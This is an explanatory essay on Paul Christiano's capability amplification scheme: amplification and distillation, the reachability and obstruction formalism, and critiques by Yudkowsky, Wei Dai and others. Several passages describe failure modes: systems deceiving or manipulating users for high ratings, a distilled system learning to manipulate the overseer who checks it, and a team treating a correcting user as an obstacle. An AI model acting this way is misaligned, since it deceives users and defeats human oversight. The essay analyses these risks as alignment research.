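# Capability amplification and the definition of good behaviour beyond human reach

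## What is capability amplification, and why define good behaviour by it?

In October 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to define "good behaviour" for AI systems that make better decisions than people. We can judge a weak system by looking at what it does, but our judgment fails when the system is strong. He proposed building up this definition in small steps, by starting with human judgment, finding a procedure that turns any decision-maker into a slightly better one, and repeating it. He called the procedure capability amplification. This left him with the question of whether we can sensibly define good behaviour for AI systems that no such chain of steps can reach, if any exist.

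Amplification works on policies. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess program maps board positions to moves, and a question-answering system maps questions to answers. A person at a desk with a day to spare also counts as a policy. A policy's overseer is the person or other machine that evaluates its actions. This can be hard, because overseers can't always tell good work from bad by looking. Taylor et al. (2016) listed eight research topics for safe machine learning, including how to train a system so that its actions help an overseer assess its performance accurately.

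Christiano told the podcast host Filan (2021) that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition concerns motives, so an assistant who buys you apples because it sincerely believes you like them is aligned, even if you would rather have had oranges. Christiano worries mostly about the number of misaligned systems. He pictures an economy with ten bad employees for every human being, where people are like a rich man who gives orders to his subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens. In 2021 he guessed that failures of alignment make the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation. But a system that tries to do what we want needs some account of what we want. Christiano thinks this part of the definition is even less clear than the part about trying, and capability amplification is an attempt to supply that account.

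### Specifications that fall short

The obvious way to specify good behaviour is to tell the machine to do what a particular person would do. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from his blog on AI control, Christiano grants that such a "copycat" has one great attraction, in that it never does anything the person would not do. This rules out most catastrophes. For example, the copycat will not try to take over the world unless the person would do so in its place.

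A common complaint about training AI systems to copy humans is that a copy of a human is no better than a human, and we want AI systems to improve on human abilities. Christiano thought a machine could avoid this limit by copying a human who has the help of another machine, which is an early form of amplification. But he could not solve a second problem, which is that a machine with different abilities cannot copy a human exactly, and an inexact copy can be a very bad one. Suppose a human stacks blocks in about three seconds, succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but the human never does that, so the robot that best mimics the human fails every time. It matches the human in 5 per cent of trials,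 whereas a robot that stacked slowly would never match. The result is the same under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Taken from robot to human, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), about 3, for the robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016, and explain why they think each is wrong. If they are right, imitation is safer to build than its critics feared, but that would not help with the tasks at issue here, which no human can do or demonstrate.

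Another option, training the machine to do whatever looks good to people, is flawed because we want AI systems to improve on human judgment as well as human skill, and because people are fairly easy to fool. In Christiano's example, a machine asked for an original picture hands over an existing one with a few changes. The machine needs only one picture to make the copy, but a judge would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure of catching it. Even a judge who is cleverer than the machine can miss the trick, because the judge lacks the machine's information about how it produced the picture. The problem gets worse as training gets more effective. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider a system that learns to maximise the satisfaction its users report. Reported satisfaction tracks real benefit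 reasonably well until a system optimises it hard, at which point the system may deceive users or manipulate them into giving high ratings.

Writing down a goal instead is difficult because our real goals are enormously complicated, and Christiano regards stating them precisely as a massive project in itself. "Minimise the probability that the bridge falls down" is precise enough for a machine, but an engineer who cared about nothing else would keep all traffic off the bridge. Defining a good action as one with good long-run consequences might work as philosophy, since we often care about results over years or decades, but it is close to useless for training a machine because the results arrive decades late. Christiano and colleagues give the example of designing a public transit system, where one could learn from the long-term health of existing systems but would have to wait ten years for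 each new data point.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In 2016 Christiano called inverse reinforcement learning probably the most plausible alternative to amplification. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people specify a numerical reward and train a system to collect as much of it as it can. In the inverse version, a system observes what people do, infers what reward they are pursuing, and then pursues it on their behalf, perhaps asking clarifying questions along the way. Christiano expected this approach to leave hard philosophical problems unsolved and to need something like amplification anyway.

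Christiano explains his reasons most clearly in a companion essay on goal inference, where he simplifies the problem to a version that should be easy. The machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a given human would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He thinks even this "easy goal inference problem" is wide open.

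Human error is the obstacle to building a machine that does better than the human it learns from. A more accurate model is normally a better one in machine learning, but a perfectly accurate model of a human only produces a perfect mimic. To do better, the machine has to separate behaviour that expresses what the human wants from behaviour that is a mistake, and discard the mistakes. Accuracy can't determine where to draw that line. A man who loses at chess every evening could be a poor player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose, and both accounts predict his moves equally well. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the model is not identifiable, because we never observe the ground truth about human preferences.

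Existing methods assume very simple errors, such as random noise on top of a tendency to choose better actions. Christiano accepts that this works in narrow domains like driving from one place to another, but doubts that it extends to designing a city or running a company, because human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The likeliest principled answer to what the brain is optimising is "reproductive success", which nobody wants an AI system to pursue for them. He suspects that progress in cognitive science may show only that the question was badly posed. This seems right, but it shows only that a theory of human error would be hard to develop and doesn't rule one out.

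### From a policy A to a better policy A⁺

Capability amplification uses a policy A to carry out a better policy, written A⁺. We have to describe the procedure for doing this, but we don't have to define what makes a policy good. Christiano calls A⁺ better if, roughly, we would be happier with it than with A in the situations we expect to arise.

A⁺ can be slow. Christiano supposes, for example, that A runs in one second and that the procedure has one day, which is enough time for 86,400 runs of A in sequence and many more in parallel. The procedure receives an observation, produces an action, and repeats this until the day is over. After that it answers every observation with a "nil" action, which does nothing, so one way for a policy to be better is to keep going for longer. Within the day, the procedure can do almost anything. It can start any number of agents that run A, copy them, and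 have them talk to one another. People can take part too, with whatever tools they have, and they may ignore A and work a problem out from scratch if they find that easier.

This last permission lets the process start from the trivial policy, written ∅, which answers every observation with nil. This policy gives people no help, so ∅⁺ is whatever they can do by themselves in the time available. All later steps build on this initial human judgment.

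Christiano's own illustration shortens the time limit to twenty seconds. Suppose that A is a question-answering system, and the question is which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar. Put directly, the question gets the reply "I don't know." A person with access to A then goes about it as follows:

1. The person asks A how one quantifies solubility in water. A answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
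2. The person asks how much table salt dissolves in a litre of water. A answers 360 grams.
3. The person asks how much sugar dissolves in a litre of water. A answers 2 kilograms.
4. The person compares the two figures and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. (The exact ratio is nearer five and a half.)

By definition, the reply in the last step is A⁺'s answer to the original question. A had all the facts but could not put them together. The person supplied the plan and a division. If A had been wrong about the salt, A⁺ would have been wrong too, unless the person thought to check.

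Everyone can agree on the right answer in this example. Transit planning is a better test of the idea because the answers to the smaller questions cannot be combined by arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person comparing two designs who asks separate copies of an AI system to estimate costs, forecast use, look for risks, and work out which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. The person then has to weigh risks against savings, and next year's disruption against benefits in thirty years. No external standard settles these trade-offs, and the goal is implicit in how the person combines the answers. The hope is that a system that learns from enough such combinations will learn the values along with the skill.

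### Four ways to amplify

One way to amplify a policy is to have a person type questions to a machine. In an appendix, Christiano sketched four more general schemes, each extending the one before.

The simplest amplification procedure gives a policy, A, a hint from a copy of itself. For each observation, the procedure starts a fresh agent that runs A, shows it the observation, and asks it for a hint that would help another copy respond. It then discards this agent and passes the observation and the hint to a "leader", also running A, which chooses the action. The pair has twice as long to think as A alone. The hint may not be very good, but it only has to be better than no hint.

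Next, the leader gets the power to create new agents, each with an identifying number, to copy existing agents, and to put questions to any of them by number. It can do this for as long as it likes before it names the action to take. A hint from a copy is the special case in which the leader creates one agent and asks it one question.

The next step, recursion, lets every agent create and question further agents, which only the leader could do before. Messages can now also contain pointers to agents, which gets around the limit on how much one message can hold. For example, a long report could be stored as a top agent that points to one agent for each chapter, each of which points to one agent for each page. Anyone who needed the report would receive only a pointer to the top agent. The leader can also copy itself, which is useful once it has built up an understanding of the case.

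The last scheme, which Christiano calls universal, adds a large external memory and the ability to run programs on it. The procedure writes the observation into memory and gives the leader its location, so an observation can be far too big for any single agent to take in. An agent can write a program, run it on the memory and read the output, or ask another agent whether some stretch of memory differs from random bytes. The leader can also let a program choose the final action by instructing the procedure to output whatever action the program returns. Christiano later described a more formal version, "meta-execution", as his best proposal at the time.

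### Amplify, train, repeat

An amplified policy that needs a day for what A does in a second is of little practical use. And the cost multiplies if one amplifies the result again. If each agent puts ten questions to agents a level below, then six levels down a million of them are at work. (Continue the tree without end, with a human at every node, and you have the idealisation called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".) So Christiano paired amplification with training, in a loop:

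1. Start with A₀ = ∅, the policy that does nothing.
2. Amplify it to get A₀⁺, which is slow and expensive.
3. Use A₀⁺ to evaluate behaviour, and so to define a reward, and train a fast policy A₁ on that reward until it is better than A₀.
4. Amplify A₁ to get A₁⁺, train A₂, and continue.

In the training step, usually called distillation, a fast system is trained to reproduce the behaviour of a slow one or to satisfy the slow one's standards.

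A year later Christiano found a working precedent in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) explains that the program learns one function to predict which move it will end up choosing and another to predict who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of search guided by both functions. It then trains the move-predictor to predict that move directly, without searching. A better predictor improves the search, which gives the predictor a better target, and the cycle repeats. Introducing a lesson by Eric Jang on how to build such a program, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast also says that the search suggests a strictly better action to learn from at every move, whereas plain reinforcement learning for language models has to work out which of a hundred thousand or more tokens produced the right answer.

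The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is slightly too favourable to amplification. Every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides move at random, and that result keeps the learning tied to the facts. Amplification has no final score, so it depends on the human at the bottom and the care with which each step builds on the one below to keep it on track, if anything does. Readers raised this difference in the comments on Christiano's post, and a reply granted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable. Christiano also said clearly that using Go-style search to pursue a simple real-world goal would not keep a system aligned, though he hoped that letting an already well-meaning policy "think longer" might.

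The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues defines the loop precisely. Amplify^H(X) denotes a human expert H working with several copies of the machine X. The human receives a question Q, asks X a subquestion Q₁, gets an answer A₁, repeats this for k subquestions in total, and then gives a final answer A. X learns to predict A from Q alone. Because human time is limited, another model H′ learns to imitate how the human picks subquestions and combines the answers, and H′ replaces H in producing most of the training data. At first X answers at random, so the amplified system is no better than the human alone. As X learns to answer easy questions, the human can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones.

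One of Christiano and colleagues' toy problems shows how the process works. Take a permutation σ, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place. X has to work out where an item x ends up after σ is applied n times, for n up to 63. To find σ⁶(x), H asks X for σ³(x), calls the answer y, and asks for σ³(y). If n is odd, H applies σ once more at the end. H can look up a single application without help, so X first learns the answers for n = 2 and 3, then for 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63, without anyone giving it the correct answer to a hard case. X learned this and four similar tasks almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break up real questions in this way.

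Distillation makes X efficient, but it also discards the tree of subquestions that was the reason to trust the amplified system's answers. X learns to match those answers and may reach them by quite different means, using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. One commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of the whole approach.

### Is the problem any easier this way?

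Christiano thought capability amplification was easier than alignment as a whole in two ways. It starts from a policy that is already nearly as good as the one it has to produce, so there is no need to construct a good policy from scratch. It can also be slow, taking a day to improve on a policy that takes a second, whereas alignment as a whole requires an efficient policy.

The head start may help less than it seems to. One reader of the 2016 post objected that if a weak policy were enough to get a stronger one easily, we could start with a neural network full of random numbers, apply the trick repeatedly, and be done. A head start helps only if the starting policy is already aligned, as a human's roughly is. The allowance of time and computing power seems to be the larger concession, as the reader also thought, because a human who could think for a very long time might well do things that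 we would now call superhuman. Whether many short stretches of thinking add up to one long one is a separate question.

Christiano wrote that if amplification turned out to contain the hard part of alignment, then alignment would have almost nothing to do with the technical work of building an intelligent machine, and that this would change how people think about alignment. But he judged amplification less tractable than the other problems on his list, and a poor choice for machine-learning researchers, though a better one for people inclined towards philosophy. He also admitted in 2016 that it "may effectively be a restatement of the original problem". By October 2017 he was calling a version of it tractable and open to experiment.

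That admission matters more than its place in his conclusion suggests, because the definition depends on the word "better". Anybody can see that A⁺ has improved on "I don't know" when the question is about salt and sugar. When A is already close to the limit of what people can follow, someone still has to recognise that A⁺ is better and explain why, and it is not obvious that this is easier than saying what good behaviour is. If at some point nobody can do this, or if the steps run out before they get to the policies we care about, those policies are not reachable, and the procedure does not define what it would mean for them to behave well.

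## When is a policy out of reach of amplified human judgment?

Whether the steps run out depends on what counts as a step. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019; a repost of his 2016 essay) defines a step using a class of policies, a way to rank them, and a rule for which policy may come next in a chain.

The class contains the policies that we can run efficiently, such as all those that a ten-layer neural network can compute. We write A ⪰ B if we are at least as happy with A as with B in every situation we think might arise in practice. If A gives better medical advice than B but worse legal advice, and people are going to ask for both, then neither A ⪰ B nor B ⪰ A holds. Because it can leave pairs of policies unranked, ⪰ is called a partial order.

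A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, which means that amplifying A once gives something at least as good as C. C is also reachable from A if some policy B in the class is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. So C is reachable if a chain of policies in the class leads from A to C, where amplifying each policy gives something at least as good as the next.

The next policy may be worse than the amplification because it has to be fast, and distillation usually loses something. For example, the move-predictor that *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes can be weaker than the search it learns from and still make the next search stronger.

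Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later asked much the same question about people, namely whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

### Obstructions

To show that a policy is reachable, one can exhibit a chain. To show that it is unreachable, one needs an argument that covers every possible chain, and Christiano's term for the object that supplies it is an obstruction. Divide the class into two parts, L and H, neither of them empty. The division is an obstruction if amplifying a policy in L never yields one at least as good as a policy in H. (H here is a set of policies, not the human expert of the 2018 paper.)

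Christiano says that obstructions are "dual" to reachability, in that there is an obstruction whenever there is an unreachable policy. To prove this, we can draw an arrow from policy A to policy C whenever A⁺ ⪰ C. A policy is reachable from ∅ if we can get to it by following arrows. Let L contain ∅ and everything reachable from it, and let H contain the rest. If an arrow ran from some A in L to some C in H, we could reach C from ∅ by going through A, so C would be in L rather than H. So no arrow runs from L to H, and the two sets form an obstruction.

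The converse holds too. If an obstruction has ∅ in L, then no policy in H is reachable from ∅, because a chain from ∅ to that policy would need an arrow from L to H, and there is none. So a policy is unreachable from ∅ exactly when some obstruction separates the two. The proof assumes only that ⪰ either holds or fails for each pair, so it works even if the ranking leaves many pairs unranked.

Christiano hopes that research will produce both an amplification procedure that reaches many policies and an obstruction which implies that no more are reachable. The obstruction in the proof doesn't help, because defining H as "everything we can't reach" doesn't describe what is in it. A useful obstruction needs an independent description, often a numerical score. For example, we might score policies by the longest argument they can follow, and try to show that amplification never gets them past a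 certain length. A scoring function counts as an obstruction if splitting the policies at some threshold ℓ gives an obstruction, with those scoring exactly ℓ all placed in either the lower or the upper group.

The definition allows both versions because the threshold can fall on either side. If scores run from 0 to 1 and every amplification halves the distance to 1, then a policy that starts at 0 goes to ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on but never reaches 1, so a score of exactly 1 belongs to H. Christiano also informally describes the idea as a score that amplification "cannot always increase". Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, added that this must mean increase to its maximum. Otherwise every score with a highest value would count as an obstruction, because nothing can raise a policy already at the maximum.

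### Seven policies

An invented example shows how these definitions behave. Let the class contain seven policies, scored from 0 (the policy that does nothing) to 6, and suppose that amplification has these effects:

| Score of A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A⁺ | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Repeated amplification alone goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, and stays there. But the definition also lets us step down from 2 to 1, because a policy in a chain may be worse than the amplification of the policy before it. Amplifying 1 gives 5, and 4 is then reachable too, because 4 is worse than 5. Policy 6 is never reached, since no other policy amplifies to 6. So L contains policies 0 to 5, and H contains only 6.

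The ceiling that amplification reaches is not necessarily the boundary of H. In the example the ceiling is at 3, but a line between 3 and 4 is not an obstruction, because policy 1 lies below the line and amplifies to 5. rmoehn, another reader, guessed that we amplify until we hit a ceiling, perhaps a fixed point, and that H is whatever remains unreachable. rmoehn also thought the definition circular, because the ranking already assumes some notion of good behaviour.

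Shah at first expected a simpler definition, in which C is reachable from A if amplifying A some number of times gives something at least as good as C. Under this definition, 1 is reachable from 0 and 5 is reachable from 1, but 5 is not reachable from 0. Shah pointed out that obstructions don't fit such a definition. The policies reachable from 0 would be those up to 3, but an arrow would run from 1, inside the set, to 5, outside it. Christiano's definition follows the arrows as far as they go, so no arrow leads out of the reachable set.

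Which policies are in H depends on how we amplify. If a different procedure took policy 1 only as far as 3, then 4 and 5 would join 6 in H. The same would happen if we kept the procedure but removed policy 1 from the class, perhaps because a ten-layer network can't compute it. The network might be able to compute policy 5 and still have no way to reach it.

The time limit matters as well. In the permutation task from the 2018 experiments, if the human has time for two questions, each round roughly doubles the number of applications of the rule that the system can handle. With time for only one question, the number grows by one each round. With no time for questions it doesn't grow, so every policy that can handle more than the single application a human can look up falls into H. A policy is therefore out of reach only relative to a procedure, a time limit and a class. Showing that it is out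 of reach of amplified human judgment in general would require ruling out every procedure that people could use.

### Who chooses the stepping stone?

Stepping down from 2 to 1 is the right move in the example, but only someone who has seen the whole table would know that. Chris_Leong objected that amplifying a worse policy may give a better result than amplifying a better one, so the definition isn't very useful without a method for choosing which worse policy to amplify. He doubted that anyone could find such a method.

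A worse policy can amplify better because the ranking covers only the situations we expect a policy to meet in use, and amplification involves other questions. For example, one assistant might give customers good finished answers, while another can only list the smaller questions that an answer depends on. Customers would prefer the first assistant, but a team trying to solve a harder problem might get further with the second.

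Hoagy agreed with the objection and argued that exponentially many policies are no better than A⁺. Some of them may amplify to something beyond A⁺, but there is no clear way to tell which. Even a tiny network with 1,000 connections, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, a number with 302 digits, and testing a single one could take a day. Hoagy concluded that the definition needs to be stronger.

This is a good objection to the claim that a policy is reachable, if all we know is that a chain exists. It doesn't weaken a claim that a policy is unreachable, because an obstruction rules out every chain, including those that people could build in practice and those that only a very lucky guesser would find.

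The problem would disappear if amplification preserved the ranking, so that A ⪰ B always implied A⁺ ⪰ B⁺. Suppose one person starts from ∅ and amplifies repeatedly, losing nothing in training, while another builds some other chain from ∅. If at some stage the first has policy A and the second has policy B, with A ⪰ B, then the first moves to A⁺ and the second can move to nothing better than B⁺. The first person therefore never falls behind, and stepping down to a worse policy gains nothing. The seven policies break this rule, since 2 is better than 1 but amplifies only to 3, while 1 amplifies to something better.

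Christiano seems to rely on something like this rule when he looks for the limit of amplification. In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, he notes that ∅⁺ is a simple computation that calls a human with tools. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls both the human and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ calls only the human, we can rewrite ∅⁺⁺ as a computation that calls only the human, and we can do the same at every later stage. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a limit, which he calls Ω and which is very similar to HCH. Ω has a short description in terms of the human, though no computer could run it.

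Christiano then says that if there is anything Ω can't do, we have found an unreachable policy. This is false in the seven-policy example, where repeated amplification settles at policy 3. Ω therefore does no better than policy 3, but policies 4 and 5 are reachable. His inference holds if amplification preserves the ranking. A skilful enough procedure might ensure this by having a good policy imitate a worse one whenever that would help. People working together could perhaps do this, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

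### When two policies cannot be ranked

Unlike real policies, the seven policies lie on a single scale. Christiano also describes a chain as one where each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the policy before it. On a single scale, this is equivalent to saying that the amplification is at least as good as the next policy. With a partial order, as Shah noticed, the two conditions differ, because a policy may be no better than the amplification only because the two can't be ranked.

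A superb policy might make one silly mistake, on a question that A⁺ gets right. It would then not count as better than A⁺, so the loose wording would let it come next in the chain even if A⁺ were much worse overall. Another round of amplification might then correct the mistake, taking us from a poor policy to a superb one in two steps. Almost every policy would count as reachable. Shah's rewording prevents this by requiring the amplification of each policy to be at least as good as the next policy in the chain.

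The correct wording errs in the other direction, because it puts weak policies in H as well as strong ones. If C does better than A⁺ in even one situation, A⁺ does not match C. So a policy that is useless at everything except one question, whose answer no chain can supply, is in H along with the most capable policies in the class.

Hoagy suggested ranking policies by how happy we are with them on average, over the situations we expect to arise. If we can express that happiness in numbers, we can compare any two policies, and the useless policy with its single answer ranks low, as it should. Hoagy admitted that the average is a much weaker standard, and proposed using it in the definition while still expecting amplification to produce strictly better policies.

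A policy can have a high average score and still fail disastrously in some situations, though. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations. Policy A scores 6 in all of them, while policy B scores 7 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. B's average is 6.93, so B ranks above A despite failing completely in one case. B would rank below A if we scored that failure below −93. But then somebody has to decide how bad a disaster is before we can rank the policies, and amplification was supposed to spare us from writing down such judgments.

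### A function in one person's head

Christiano works out an obstruction for a simple model in which some of the information is random. Let f be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, as if by a coin toss for each. One person knows f, and it is not stored anywhere else. That person can only handle strings of up to N bits.

Let L be the set of policies that a program could carry out by looking up f only on strings of up to N bits, if the program were written without any other knowledge of f. Let H be the rest of the class. Amplifying a policy A in L gives another policy in L. The amplified policy is a program that calls A and the person, who can only supply values of f for strings of up to N bits. If we replace each call to A with A's own program, which also looks up only those values, we get a single program that satisfies the definition of L.

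Such a program can't work out f for a string of N + 1 bits, because the coin toss for a longer string had nothing to do with the tosses for shorter ones. Most functions that people care about do let us get the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones, as when we add long numbers column by column. With f, the program can only guess. If N is 10, there are 2,048 strings of 11 bits, and the program will get about half of them right. A policy with the correct values stored in a table would get them all right, and a network of moderate size has room for the table. As Christiano says, most interesting classes will contain some policies outside L. If we score each policy by the length of string up to which it gets f right, the threshold is N.

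This shows that amplification alone never leaves L, but an obstruction requires slightly more. If people will ask about strings of 11 bits and want correct answers, no policy amplified from L is at least as good as the one with the table. But a policy could have the table and reveal it only in response to a password that no user would ever type. In ordinary use it might do nothing, so a chain could step down to it. A person who then typed the password while amplifying it would get the whole table. Like policy 1 from the example, this policy is poor in use but very good to amplify.

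To close the gap, we have to assume that whoever picks the next policy in the chain doesn't know the longer values of f either. They could then find the right table only by guessing, with a one in 2²⁰⁴⁸ chance of success. Chris_Leong's objection that nobody knows how to pick the worse policy supports the obstruction here.

Christiano calls H the "inaccessible part" of the class, meaning only that no chain of amplifications reaches it. Policies in H can still be easy to inspect, such as the one that openly uses a table of 2,048 bits, while L may contain networks too tangled for anyone to follow. The term is also unrelated to what Christiano later called "inaccessible information", which refers to facts that a model uses and we cannot check.

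How much the obstruction matters depends on what f is about, and Christiano considers three cases. If f is just noise, we would be equally happy with a policy that made up its own random bits. The ranking depends only on how happy we are with each policy, so in this case there is no obstruction.

Christiano thinks the situation "doesn't seem so bad" if f contains important information about the person's values. A system that doesn't know the finer details of what someone wants can presumably still leave decisions that depend on those details to that person.

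He worries most about the case where f contains information about how to behave effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A policy that lacks f may then lose out to one that has it, and ordinary training might produce such a policy by picking up f from data rather than from the person. For example, one firm might forecast crop prices using only amplified human judgment, while another trains a network directly on past harvests. If the network finds a pattern that no person can state or break into parts, the first firm will have worse forecasts and may go out of business.

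But coin tosses are a poor model of this last case. A network can memorise random values it has seen, but it can't predict new ones, so training would give the rival firm no advantage on next year's harvest. Know-how can cause the trouble Christiano fears only if it is regular enough for a machine to learn, yet impossible for people to assemble from smaller pieces of reasoning. The random function proves that amplification can have limits, but it gives no reason to think any real skill is of this kind.

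## Which abilities might teams of humans never reach?

The obstruction that Christiano found most interesting is a concept slightly too complicated for any single worker to grasp in the time allowed. It doesn't require a secret held in one person's head, as the random function did. His test case is a team writing a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, when each member works for one day and has never come across calculus.

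### A textbook whose authors don't understand it

The natural way to write such a book is to have at least one author who understands the theory. But there may be no sequence of lessons that takes somebody from no calculus to general relativity in a day. Ten thousand of these workers in a row have 27 years of working time between them, yet each one starts from the same point as the first. They can leave notes for their successors. As Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out, though, a note only helps if the next worker can read it in the time available. If a day with a good teacher isn't enough to learn general relativity, a day with a pile of notes won't be either. (Ought is a research organisation that studied how to divide hard thinking among many people. The workers in its account have 15 minutes each.)

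So the team would have to understand the theory collectively, with no member understanding all of it. It would still have to produce individual sentences that state the theory correctly, and someone would have to choose between a right sentence and a nearly right one. Universities and firms avoid this problem by keeping people on for years, and Christiano thinks the usual methods of collaboration have little to offer here. He also considered an apparently easier task, in which the team only has to judge an expert's argument quickly. He suspects it is about as hard, because a team that could judge arguments would find it much easier to construct them too.

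Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a similar task in a 2018 critique. His workers start out knowing only arithmetic and are bright enough to reach algebra by the end of their one day. He asked how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives. People can get a feel for a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky chose this technique because he knew of no metaphor that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use it. Even if there were one, somebody who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

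Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like, but he expects that people, even those with little time each, will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a system of workers with IQs of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. Giving each worker a month might help, but the training step needs many examples of what the workers do, and Yudkowsky understood Christiano to say that nobody could collect enough month-long examples.

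In one sense the team can compute anything that a computer can. Ought notes that each worker could carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can imitate any other computer by reading and writing one symbol at a time on a tape. The team could run a program that writes physics textbooks, very slowly, without knowing that it had anything to do with physics. This makes it hard to prove that an ability is out of reach just because the workers aren't clever enough. But it doesn't help define good behaviour, because the reason for starting from people was that their judgment would guide the result, and a worker who copies symbols uses no judgment. Yudkowsky compared such a worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

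### Do good intentions carry over to the group?

Yudkowsky's main argument draws on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man does not. So if the room orders food from a restaurant, the man cannot make the order reflect his own taste.

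By the same reasoning, good people who operate the parts of a machine don't make the machine good. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they had a moral objection wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the system was using Hessian-free optimisation for good or for evil. An agent's good intentions apply to things the agent understands. Yudkowsky claimed that aligned parts aren't enough to make a system aligned, not that every group of decent people goes wrong. Christiano therefore needed a further premise, and Yudkowsky couldn't tell what it was.

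Christiano replied that he had never relied on that inference. He argued that systems become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes inside the system that search hard for whatever scores well by some measure. His plan is to build weak agents that contain no harmful process of this kind, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents can still carry out a harmful search together, and that if they do, "we're back to square one".

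*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the whole approach, describes how an AI system could learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Suppose a person runs several copies of a system on the same problem, each with a different random seed, and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan the person likes. Distillation then trains the next system to produce plans that this person quickly accepts. After a few rounds, the system may become extremely good at manipulating the person, who by then relies on the same system to check for manipulation.

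Christiano described a team that asks what the user wants, gets back a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. The second question causes a problem, even though both sound harmless, because it sets the team to optimising a description that is probably wrong somewhere. A user who tries to correct the description then becomes an obstacle. Christiano later suggested asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess, which leaves the team with a reason to go back to the user.

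A worker who sees only part of a task may also be unable to tell whether that part does any harm. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes a system driving someone to an important meeting that must decide whether it may run over a pigeon. The answer depends on whether the bird is one of thousands in an overcrowded city or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every worker the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Ought considers letting workers retrieve a record of the entire tree of questions and have other workers examine it. But the record is too large for any one of them, so they would have to examine it with the same piecemeal methods they are trying to check.

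Christiano's reply is a fair answer to the Chinese Room if the argument is meant to prove that amplification must fail. It gives less reason to think that amplification will succeed, because he had no test to separate harmful search from useful search, and a team that invents new optimisation methods is certainly searching. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can split up hard thinking at all, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

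### Skills that nobody can put into words

OpenAI stated that amplification assumes a person can identify clear smaller components of any given piece of a task. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the philosophy of AI, offered translation as a counterexample. An expert translator has absorbed many sentences along with their translations, and has formed something like a model of how one language maps onto the other. The translator may have no access to this model except by using it. They can state a few rules if asked, but those rules won't produce good translations. Giving each word of a sentence to a different person doesn't work either, because the skill applies to the whole sentence, which none of them sees.

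This is a real skill that behaves like the function f, and machines can learn it. A program trained on pairs of sentences picks up the pattern without anyone having to state it, so a firm that used one would have the kind of advantage that worried Christiano.

Christiano accepted the example and proposed to break tasks down anyway. Workers would translate a sentence without any of them seeing all of it, and the quality would fall. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to offer only advice such as "consult a dictionary". In effect, this replaces the human overseer with what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thought this might be acceptable as long as such an overseer could still work out a good policy for learning from the outside world, including from human experts. The system would then learn French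 from outside and store it in its own memory, so the overseer would never need to know any.

Dai suspected that the losses would extend beyond subjects like French to understanding requests and helping the people who make them, because these also depend on knowledge that people can't spell out. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so the impoverished overseer would take requests too literally without realising it. The overseer could learn to do better from outside sources, but Dai couldn't see what it would then add to ordinary machine learning.

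Comments in the same discussion raised two further difficulties. First, someone debugging translation software can notice that an intermediate result reads badly and trace the fault to its source, but workers who never see a whole sentence can't. Second, translating by explicit rules requires a command of linguistics, which may be harder for a machine to learn than translation itself. If so, amplification could still produce a good translator, but having to learn linguistics first would put it behind competing methods.

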